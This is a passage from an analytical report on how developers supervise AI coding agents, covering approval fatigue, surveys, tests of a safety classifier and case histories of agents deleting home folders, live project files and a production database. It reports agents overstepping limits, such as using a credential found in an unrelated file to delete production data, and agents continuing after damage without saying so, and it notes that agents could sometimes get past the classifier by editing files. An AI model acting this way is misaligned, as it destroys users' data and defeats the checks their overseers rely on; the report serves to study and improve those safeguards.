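The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the same numbers less enthusiastically, and says in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled from a low base, but about nine turns in ten still finished without interruption. A less favourable reading is that people stopped checking individual actions and made up for only a little of that by watching the agent work.

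The extra interruptions do not prove that users are paying closer attention. In Manual mode, a user can refuse a step at the prompt. Without prompts, the only way to stop the agent is to interrupt it, so some interruptions probably replace refusals. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to continue, and they may have been more relaxed about it from the start.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 user interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have done that.

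So the experienced users were mostly supervising the direction of the work. That helps a good deal when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, because the user can stop it and lose little, but much less when a command deletes a folder in under a second.

Interruptions also depend on how good the agent is. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees had less to correct, so the drop doesn't imply that they were less vigilant. Similarly, experienced customers might interrupt more often partly because their tasks are harder.

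Sometimes the agent itself stops. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 11 percent of the agent's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. For instance, an agent that has mistaken a shared database for a test copy has no reason to ask before changing it.

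*AI Agent Autonomy*, an outside study of Claude Code sessions by jellyfishresearch, counts supervision as low when a person is active for at most 30 percent of a turn. By that measure, supervision was low in 9 percent of ordinary turns and 83 percent of the longest 0.1 percent. But the study defines a turn as the time from one human input to the next, so a very long turn is almost bound to count as lightly supervised. The data also can't distinguish a person who interrupts the agent from one who only adds information.

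A randomised trial better supports the worry about lost vigilance. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. They chose the agent's preferred option 86 percent of the time, although the researchers had assigned that preference at random. Such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, and choosing a statistical method is quite different from approving a shell command. But the result suggests that a person can be present and make the final decision without exercising independent judgement.

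### A survey of 203 developers

Usage records can show how often developers clicked, but not whether they read the prompt first. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers directly in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Over five weeks in August and September, they recruited current users of coding agents through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a paid-survey platform. Participants could receive six dollars for a valid response.

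The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicate or plainly invalid. They removed another 251, all from the social media and referral channel, because the respondents had finished in under 13 minutes, compared with a median of 24 minutes in the pilot. A manual review removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

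This screening was probably necessary, but it left only a quarter of the submissions from that channel and may have removed some honest people who type fast. The sample was not meant to represent all developers. About 64 percent of respondents lived in the United States, 79 percent used Claude Code, and half used agents every day. The main estimates had the same direction in both recruitment channels, which is somewhat reassuring.

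#### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The survey asked how often people approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 203 respondents, 64 percent often did so for at least one type. The share was 61 percent among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among everyone else, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

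These totals make the habit look worse than it is because they count anyone who often approves "at least one type" of action without looking closely. Someone who does so only for web lookups and reads every other request is still included. The figures for individual types are more informative. The share of respondents who often approved an action this way was highest for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36 percent, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 percent. Destructive or privileged commands fell between the two, so at least a fifth of respondents often approved them without looking closely.

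The order roughly matches what Salerno's interviewees said about the actions they were most reluctant to allow. The level is harder to reconcile with what they said, because a fifth is a lot of people for the actions that can do the most harm.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of code changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets and two other types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. With a permission prompt, they have to predict the effect of an action that hasn't happened yet and may leave no trace in the code.

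The survey also allows a rough test of Anthropic's more favourable reading, that developers who grant more autonomy are supervising in another way. If they were, they might be expected to use more safeguards. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 kinds of development work with the use of safeguards and found no significant link in any of the 110 pairs. In 48 of 77 comparisons, higher autonomy was associated with more approval without close review.

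Fifty-seven percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their reasons for intervening resemble those in Anthropic's records. Sixty-five percent had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Twenty percent logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have trouble reconstructing an action they had missed.

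#### Knowing about incidents

In this sample, respondents who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice were less careful than those who reported none. Seventy percent of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others.

The odds were still 2.8 times as high among those aware of incidents after Wu and colleagues adjusted for recruitment channel and for how often and how long people had used agents. Adjusting for use matters because the obvious explanation is that heavy users hear about more incidents and also see more prompts. The comparison group had only 46 people, though, and the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 5.8. An "incident" could also be as common as a password written into generated code, which has little bearing on the danger of a shell command. The result makes it doubtful that warnings alone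 will make people careful, though it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes them careless.

Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more approval without close review than others for six of the seven types. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, and differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1 percent. People seem to settle on a way of working and apply it to most activities.

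Outside pressure may also play a part. Half the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. The correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is perfect), and it concerns approving code rather than setting permissions.

All of these findings are self-reported. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar command at a glance can be sensible. They didn't ask about allow rules, so a developer who had already allowed every routine command and judged only the unusual ones could give the same answer as one who faced every prompt. Claude Code was changing its default to auto mode during those weeks, so some respondents may have been seeing few prompts.

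#### What would earn an agent more freedom

Wu and colleagues asked people what would make them grant more autonomy, and coded 175 open-ended answers. Two thirds wanted the agent to be more reliable. Thirty-five percent wanted to see what it was doing and why, and one asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log". Thirty-four percent wanted firmer limits, such as permissions, approval checkpoints and protection for sensitive data, and 19 percent wanted to be able to undo or contain mistakes. Some answers fit more than one category, and 59 percent asked for at least one of these things other than reliability.

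Much of this already exists in sandboxes, read-only logins and the session records that Claude Code saves. People seem to want these things without the work of setting them up.

### Figures that are missing

No comparable public figures appear to exist for OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot or Cursor, so it's impossible to say whether Claude Code users' habits are typical. Ninety-one percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents used at least two agents, so the same developer may be strict with one and permissive with another. The June figures also don't show what happened after auto mode became the default. Many people who had used bypass mode to avoid prompts may have moved to auto mode, while others kept their existing setting.

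The most important missing number is the share of bypass sessions that run inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox around the whole program. Anthropic's 25 percent figure counts these together with sessions on an unprotected laptop. If most were isolated, the figure would largely reflect developers following the company's own advice. If most weren't, the model could run almost any command without review, using the developer's own access to files and credentials, in more than one in eight interactive sessions.

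## Do people catch a dangerous command when asked to approve it?

Approval rates can't show whether people read permission prompts, so Anthropic planted a dangerous command to test whether people were paying attention. It reported the results in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode.

### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

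Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also says how many commands only the tester or only auto mode blocked, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

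As the table shows, testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. They refused only 5 percent of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked, perhaps because the allowed commands looked less alarming. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 89.6 percent of the commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. They refused about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly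 from the start.

Fatigue within the session also can't be the main explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. If everyone had stayed as alert as the early group, roughly 870 of the 1,053 would still have approved it. Some may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the command.

### How far the result applies to real work

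The testers had little reason to care what happened to the code. A developer with a week of unsaved work in the folder might look harder at a command that deletes files. Paid testers also have an incentive to finish, and approving a prompt is the quickest way to continue. Both factors would make the testers less careful than developers at work.

Other features of the study should have made the task easier. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were more clearly dangerous than many real ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them an uninformative approval prompt contributed. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, doesn't show what it will do, so a developer could read the prompt carefully and still approve it.

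It is hard to say which of these effects is larger, so 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often a working developer would notice a dangerous command. Anthropic also leaves out useful details, including examples of the commands and the testers' level of experience. It calls them "professional testers" in the text but developers in the chart's caption. Fewer prompts might help if the testers missed the danger because they weren't looking, but if they didn't know what the command did, they needed a better explanation of it.

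The comparison is also limited to dangerous commands, so a guard that refused everything would score 100 percent despite being useless. Anthropic has separate evidence that auto mode rarely blocks harmless actions, but it doesn't report how often these testers refused harmless prompts. The study therefore can't show how well the testers distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to justify a product change that also lets its agent work longer without interruption. That is a reason to want a replication, but there doesn't appear to be one with developers and real permission prompts. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11 percent of the harmful actions. He also asked for more independent confirmation, but of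 Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity also named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in its response to a US government consultation, and Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. These firms sell agents, which are more pleasant to use with fewer prompts, so their agreement adds only a little evidence.

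### Older research on warnings and automation

The low catch rate is consistent with research on security warnings. People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Salerno and colleagues cite work on browser warnings and Android permissions as evidence that showing a prompt doesn't ensure that anyone considers it.

In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues published *Android Permissions*, which combined a survey of 308 phone users with a laboratory study of 25. Before installing an app, Android users at the time saw a list of the permissions it requested. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the list. Only 3 percent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant, so many of those who did look would have struggled to judge the request.

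But people don't ignore every warning. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt studied records of more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers for their 2013 paper *Alice in Warningland*. Users clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, a third of Firefox's, and a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. The two browsers had different users as well as different warnings, but the range is wide enough to suggest that a warning's content and design matter.

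Research on automation suggests another reason why developers might miss a bad command. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the gauges for faults. The volunteers noticed 33 percent of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and 82 percent when its reliability varied. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges missed few faults either way. The researchers called the lapse complacency. It occurred when the system was consistently reliable and the person had other work to do, as is usually the case for a developer using a good coding agent.

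Each study's setting differs in an important way from approving a coding agent's commands. Phone users see an app's permission list once, while a developer may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Browser warnings usually appear when something may be wrong, but coding agents also ask about routine commands, which should make their prompts easier to ignore.

### Recent studies of people supervising agents

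People refused bad requests much more often in the closest independent experiment than in Anthropic's study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6 percent of the overreaching ones, more than four times Anthropic's figure.

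The participants had far more favourable conditions than Anthropic's testers, though. More than a third of the requests were out of bounds, so they soon had reason to be suspicious, and each prompt described the action in plain language. They also had only 18 decisions to make and no programming to do in between. Anthropic's testers had to find one bad request among what could be dozens of ordinary ones.

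An approval in Yan's study didn't always mean that the participant had missed the problem. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many people might welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Reducing the number of prompts didn't seem to help. For a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were out of bounds. Participants refused those seven 53.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than the group that saw every prompt. A third group set rules for types of action in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. They also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said beforehand the assistant should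 never take. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Two other studies concern code rather than permissions. The first, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have been writing better code, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, and the study had no direct measure of quality to rule that out.

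In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by controlling the quality of the code themselves. They gave 36 programmers small Python tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the fault in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 in the second. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but the programmers were clearly capable of finding more faults than they did at first.

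Participants' confidence didn't show whether they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants with stronger Python skills found more faults, but those with more experience of AI agents didn't.

The programmers also seemed to lose their vigilance quickly. When a task with a hidden fault came right after one in which the checks had visibly failed, they fixed the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that one success may be enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, and a coding agent usually succeeds many times in a row.

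### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

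Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate for auto mode was 2.4 percent, and it was lower than the rate for manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the tester study, this comparison involves real projects. But users chose the mode, and they may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous, as the Gusto engineer does for production systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. If many users do, manual sessions will include more chances to damage a production system, and the gap could appear even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

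Another problem is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If a dangerous attempt gets a session flagged even when the classifier blocks it, auto mode would have many flagged sessions without harm, which would lower its percentage. That may fairly reflect the classifier's work, but it doesn't tell a developer how often an ordinary session ends in serious harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group.

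The grading model could also have misjudged what a user wanted or how much damage an action did. If it made the same mistakes in both groups, they would distort the comparison less than the individual percentages. Auto mode may well prevent harm in real use, but these figures can't show how much of the difference it caused.

### What the classifier misses

The 89 percent figure applies to clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic published less favorable results when it launched auto mode in March. A month later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk wasn't.

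| What auto mode had to judge | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real over-eager actions at Anthropic, March | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data, March | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands in the tester study, August | 11% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all dangerous actions, April | 81.0% |
| The same tasks, only actions the classifier saw, April | 70.3% |

The 17 percent is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be better or worse at catching those.

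Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. The company tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

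A stricter classifier would interrupt people more. The quick first stage on its own missed 6.6 percent of the over-eager actions, but it also blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Adding the slower second stage cut false blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Anthropic called this a substantial improvement for people who use bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully.

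The much higher rates in the last two rows come from a test designed to find the system's limits, and Ji and colleagues say these rates don't contradict Anthropic's figures. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The agent could sometimes achieve the effect of a dangerous command by editing a file instead. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and in outside adversarial testing its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after one round of improvements.

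### Dangerous commands in a year

A simple calculation shows what these rates could mean for one developer. Assume that an agent requests 25,000 commands a year, about 100 on each working day, and that 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. That makes 2.5 dangerous commands a year. If the catch rates from the tester study hold, the number that run depends on the mode as follows:

| Mode | Share of dangerous commands that run | Number a year |
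|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| Auto mode | 11% | 0.3 |
| Bypass mode | 100% | 2.5 |

On these figures, manual review prevents about one dangerous command every three years. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, so 25,000 prompts would take roughly 55 hours. Someone who clicks through manual prompts would therefore lose little protection by switching to bypass mode. Switching to auto mode would give them much more protection and require almost as little attention as bypass mode.

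The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the results scale with it. At 1 in 1,000, about 22 dangerous commands would run under manual review and about 3 under auto mode. At 1 in 100,000, a developer might work for several years under manual review without one running. Changing the rate wouldn't change the ratio between the modes, but it would affect whether the risk is worth any trouble.

That ratio depends on the catch rates. A careful developer who refused nine dangerous commands in ten would do about as well as auto mode. If people refused as many as Yan's participants did, and auto mode missed as many as the classifier did in Ji and colleagues' test, about 1.0 dangerous command a year would run under manual review and about 1.8 under auto mode, so manual review would be safer. Those rates come from very different tasks, so the reversal isn't a prediction, but it shows that auto mode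 may not be safer for every kind of mistake.

The calculation also assumes that every command gets reviewed. A user in manual mode who has an allow rule for Python has already approved some of the dangerous commands, so the figure for that user is closer to the one for bypass mode. The calculation also assumes that blocking a command prevents the damage, but the agent may find another way to cause it.

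Counting dangerous commands also leaves out how much damage each one does. Suppose one takes an hour to repair in a disposable container without production credentials, and 100 hours on a laptop that holds them. Repairs would then take about 2.5 hours a year with bypass mode in the container, about 28 with auto mode on the laptop, and 216 with manual review on the laptop. These repair times are invented, but if they differ that much, where the agent runs matters more than who approves its commands.

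## Accidents: files and databases that agents have deleted

Developers have described losing files or databases to coding agents and, in several cases, have named the command that deleted them. Most of these incidents are known only from one person's account, and few outsiders have seen the logs. The main exception is PocketOS, a small software company whose hosting provider published its own account.

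### Commands that expanded to the home folder

On Linux and macOS, the shell rewrites parts of a command before running it. If a word begins with an unquoted `~`, the shell replaces the `~` with the path of the user's home folder, such as `/Users/ana`. The deletion program `rm` then receives the full path. With the options `-rf`, `rm` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking, and the files don't go to the Trash.

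In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository. The agent ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items in the deletion command were folders in the project, and the fourth, `~/`, was the user's home folder. Nobody knows why the agent added it. According to *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of the user's post, the losses included the desktop, the keychain (where macOS stores passwords) and Claude's login. The user learned the cause by showing the log to Claude, which identified the command. Willison (2025) quoted that diagnosis on his blog.

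Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, wrote in an article about the case that the user recovered nothing because the Mac's drive had already erased the freed space. In the user's post, they were still asking whether the loss was reversible. Docker also links the accident to bypass mode, but the post doesn't mention a permission mode.

The same article describes two earlier reports that users filed on Claude Code's GitHub page. In issue 12637, from November 2025, Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. This can happen when a path such as `~/backups` is in quotation marks, because the shell doesn't expand a quoted `~` to the home folder's path. The agent later noticed the stray folder and tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The `~` wasn't quoted this time, so the shell expanded it and `rm` deleted the home folder. The command `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the stray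 folder instead. Docker doesn't give the permission mode or say whether the user recovered anything.

Issue 10077 may be the most important of these reports, because the user reportedly hadn't turned off permission prompts. Mike Wolak filed it in October 2025, after Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root of the file system on his Ubuntu installation inside Windows. His log showed thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders, which his ordinary account couldn't change. But the account could delete every file he owned, and all of them were gone. Anthropic labelled the issue a bug and a security matter.

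Docker blames a permission check that didn't account for how the command would expand, but doesn't quote the command. It could have been `rm -rf /*`. The standard Linux `rm` refuses to delete `/` itself, but the shell turns `/*` into a list of the folders below it, which `rm` accepts. It is unclear whether Wolak approved a prompt or never saw one, which matters for judging how well manual review works. Docker also puts issue 12637 two weeks after Wolak's report, although the dates in its article are more than five weeks apart.

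In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a user of the code editor Cursor says its agent also ran such a command, `rm -rf ~ && ls -la`, without confirmation while helping with a web demo. macOS's built-in protections blocked some of the deletions. Newer models may still delete files by mistake. The CyberSec Guru, a security website, describes a later loss at the Mythic Society, a research organisation in Bengaluru. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Fable 5 model, was clearing an application's cache and deleted other data because of a quoting error. That account also depends on a GitHub report by the person affected.

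Claude Code's current safeguard for critical paths should catch `rm -rf ~/` and `rm -rf ~`, even in bypass mode, but it might not catch the same deletion inside a script.

### A cleanup step that reused a variable

The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home folder in August 2026 while his agent was building a protection against accidental deletion (Guillemot, 2026, *Bad news*). His agents had been filling `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of leftovers, so he asked Claude, running the Fable model, to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` that the system would empty later.

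Fable wrote a script to check which agents were still running, so that their files wouldn't disappear while in use. Guillemot told it that the script seemed too complicated. It then began an adversarial review of its own design, looking for flaws, though he hadn't asked it to. The review twice triggered a safety classifier, which switched the session first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 correctly pointed out that `/tmp` might contain a symbolic link (a pointer to a folder somewhere else), which a careless deletion could follow. It wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`, and tested it by trying to delete the home folder.

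Guillemot says simply that the script didn't work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the check did recognise the home folder as dangerous, and the deletion came from the cleanup step at the end of the test. That step used the same variable name as the test itself. The published accounts don't include the script, but a mistake of this kind looks roughly like this:

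```
target="$HOME"
safe_delete "$target"   # refuses, as intended
rm -rf "$target"        # should have removed the test's own files
```

The second line passes the test. The third deletes the home folder, because `target` still holds its path.

Guillemot stopped the process too late to save the 700 GB folder, which included a week's work. The AI session logs survived, as did the junk files in `/tmp` that he had wanted to delete. He recovered most of his data, because many of his files were also on GitHub and OpenAI's Codex pieced together others from fragments on the disk, including old copies and session logs. But he had no daily backup and had to rebuild a working environment he had used for years.

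Neither account gives the permission mode or a response from Anthropic. Auto mode had become the default on most paid plans twelve days earlier, so its classifier may have allowed the test, but Guillemot could have chosen another mode. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to Opus 4.8 contributed, since Fable 5 is better at coding. That's plausible, but we can't tell from one run with Opus 4.8 what Fable 5 would have done.

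### Links that led to live files

In September 2026, a deletion that followed a link, the same danger Opus 4.8 had spotted in Guillemot's session, destroyed another developer's project. The developer's Reddit post has since disappeared, leaving mostly press coverage. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer had asked Claude Code for 11 repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data. The developer had sensibly told the agent to copy the relevant files, work on the copies, test the repairs and leave the live files alone.

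Ten of the jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a mirror, a copy of the project for testing. It contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live project.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes how an agent deleted live files along with an old mirror. The project's own script, `build_mirror.py`, couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script to remove the old one. The cleanup script had a safeguard for linked folders, but it didn't protect the folders nested below them. In 103 seconds the script removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were live.

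The deletion also affected the project's Git history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had the files' contents. The user admitted to "not properly using GitHub", where a second copy of the history could have been safe. Commenters suggested file-recovery software, but neither article reports that the user recovered anything, or mentions a permission mode or a response from Anthropic.

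The agent reported the damage at once: "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analyzed 290 public reports, found that agents carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of the cases where their reaction was known.

### A token the agent found on disk

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its production database about a day after it happened, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, on 24 April 2026 when it ran into a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting provider Railway.

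To do that, the agent needed a Railway token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the command `volumeDelete`, which deleted the production data within nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they appeared to have been deleted too.

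The agent overreached by using a token meant for another job, but it may also have been mistaken about what it was deleting. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's later explanation isn't a record of how it chose the action. Such an explanation can be convincing but wrong, so the request to Railway is much better evidence than what the agent wrote afterward.

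Crane restored a backup that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the customer got everything back. Railway also disputed Crane's description of the backups. It keeps off-site copies for disasters, and it says that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

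Crane and Railway agree that the token had far more access than its job required. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and made a broad token the easiest to create.

Railway also changed how deletion works. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletions through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee told them in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that API deletions were permanent, as the documentation said. After the PocketOS case, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that it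 had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the request. His project rules told the agent not to take destructive actions, but such rules are only text that the model reads, and nothing enforces them.

Later retellings changed the facts. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an Amazon key, deleted the database and then looked for the backups. In the original accounts, Crane and Railway both say that the agent used a Railway token and made a single request. Their accounts suggest that the provider deleted far more than the agent probably expected, whereas Smith's version gives the impression that the agent was looking for things to destroy.

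### What could have prevented each loss

The entries below are inferences from how each loss happened, because nobody who reported these accidents re-ran them with better precautions. The container in the third column holds only a copy of the project, and its owner checks any changes before bringing them back.

| Loss | Reading the prompt | Container with only a copy of the project | Narrow credentials | Backup off the machine |
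|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolak's files, October 2025 | Unclear, because the exact command isn't known | Would probably have prevented it | No effect | Would have limited it to recent work |
| Home folder, `rm -rf ~`, November 2025 | Would probably have prevented it, if the user knew what `~` meant | Would probably have prevented it | No effect | Would have limited it to recent work |
| Home folder, `~/` at the end, December 2025 | Would probably have prevented it, if the user read to the end | Would probably have prevented it | No effect | Would have limited it to recent work |
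| Guillemot's 700 GB, August 2026 | Probably too hard to spot | Would probably have prevented it | No effect | Would have limited it to recent work |
| 48,218 live files, September 2026 | Probably too hard to spot | Would probably have prevented it, if the links led nowhere outside the container | No effect | Would have limited it to recent work |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Might have prevented it | Would have prevented it only if the token wasn't in the copy | Would probably have prevented it | A copy outside Railway would have limited it to recent data |

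Reading a command before approving it helps most when the command is short and the danger is visible, but even then it takes some care. A developer named Walker wrote that the first half of the December command looked fine to him, and that an existing approval for `rm` would have made reading it irrelevant. Guillemot would have had to notice that two lines of a test shared a variable, and in the September case a reader would have had to know how the cleanup script treated folders beneath a Windows junction. Most people approving a script in the middle of other work wouldn't check either of those things.

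The PocketOS request contained a clear warning, `volumeDelete`, and anyone who saw it during a staging task might have asked why the agent wanted to delete anything. But the request identified the volume only by a long code, so it didn't show that the volume held production data.

Narrow credentials wouldn't have helped in five of the six cases because the developer's own account already had permission to delete the files. For PocketOS they would probably have been the best protection, since Railway would have refused to delete a volume for a token that could only manage domains.

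The container column applies only if the agent works on a copy of the files, because mounting the project folder would leave the originals exposed. In the 290 public reports, 42 percent of the harm reached beyond the project, and a container with a mounted folder would do little about the other 58 percent. Guillemot's accident happened while he was testing his new tool, and a container would have protected him then. He would still have had to run the tool outside the container eventually, since its purpose was to clean up his real machine.

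Of these measures, only a backup would have reduced the damage in every case, though it doesn't prevent deletions. It has to keep old versions and be stored somewhere the agent can't reach. Docker's article describes an investor, Nick Davidov, who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent, to organise his wife's desktop. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. The couple got them back only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. After that, the online copy would probably have been gone too.

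### The argument that these are user errors

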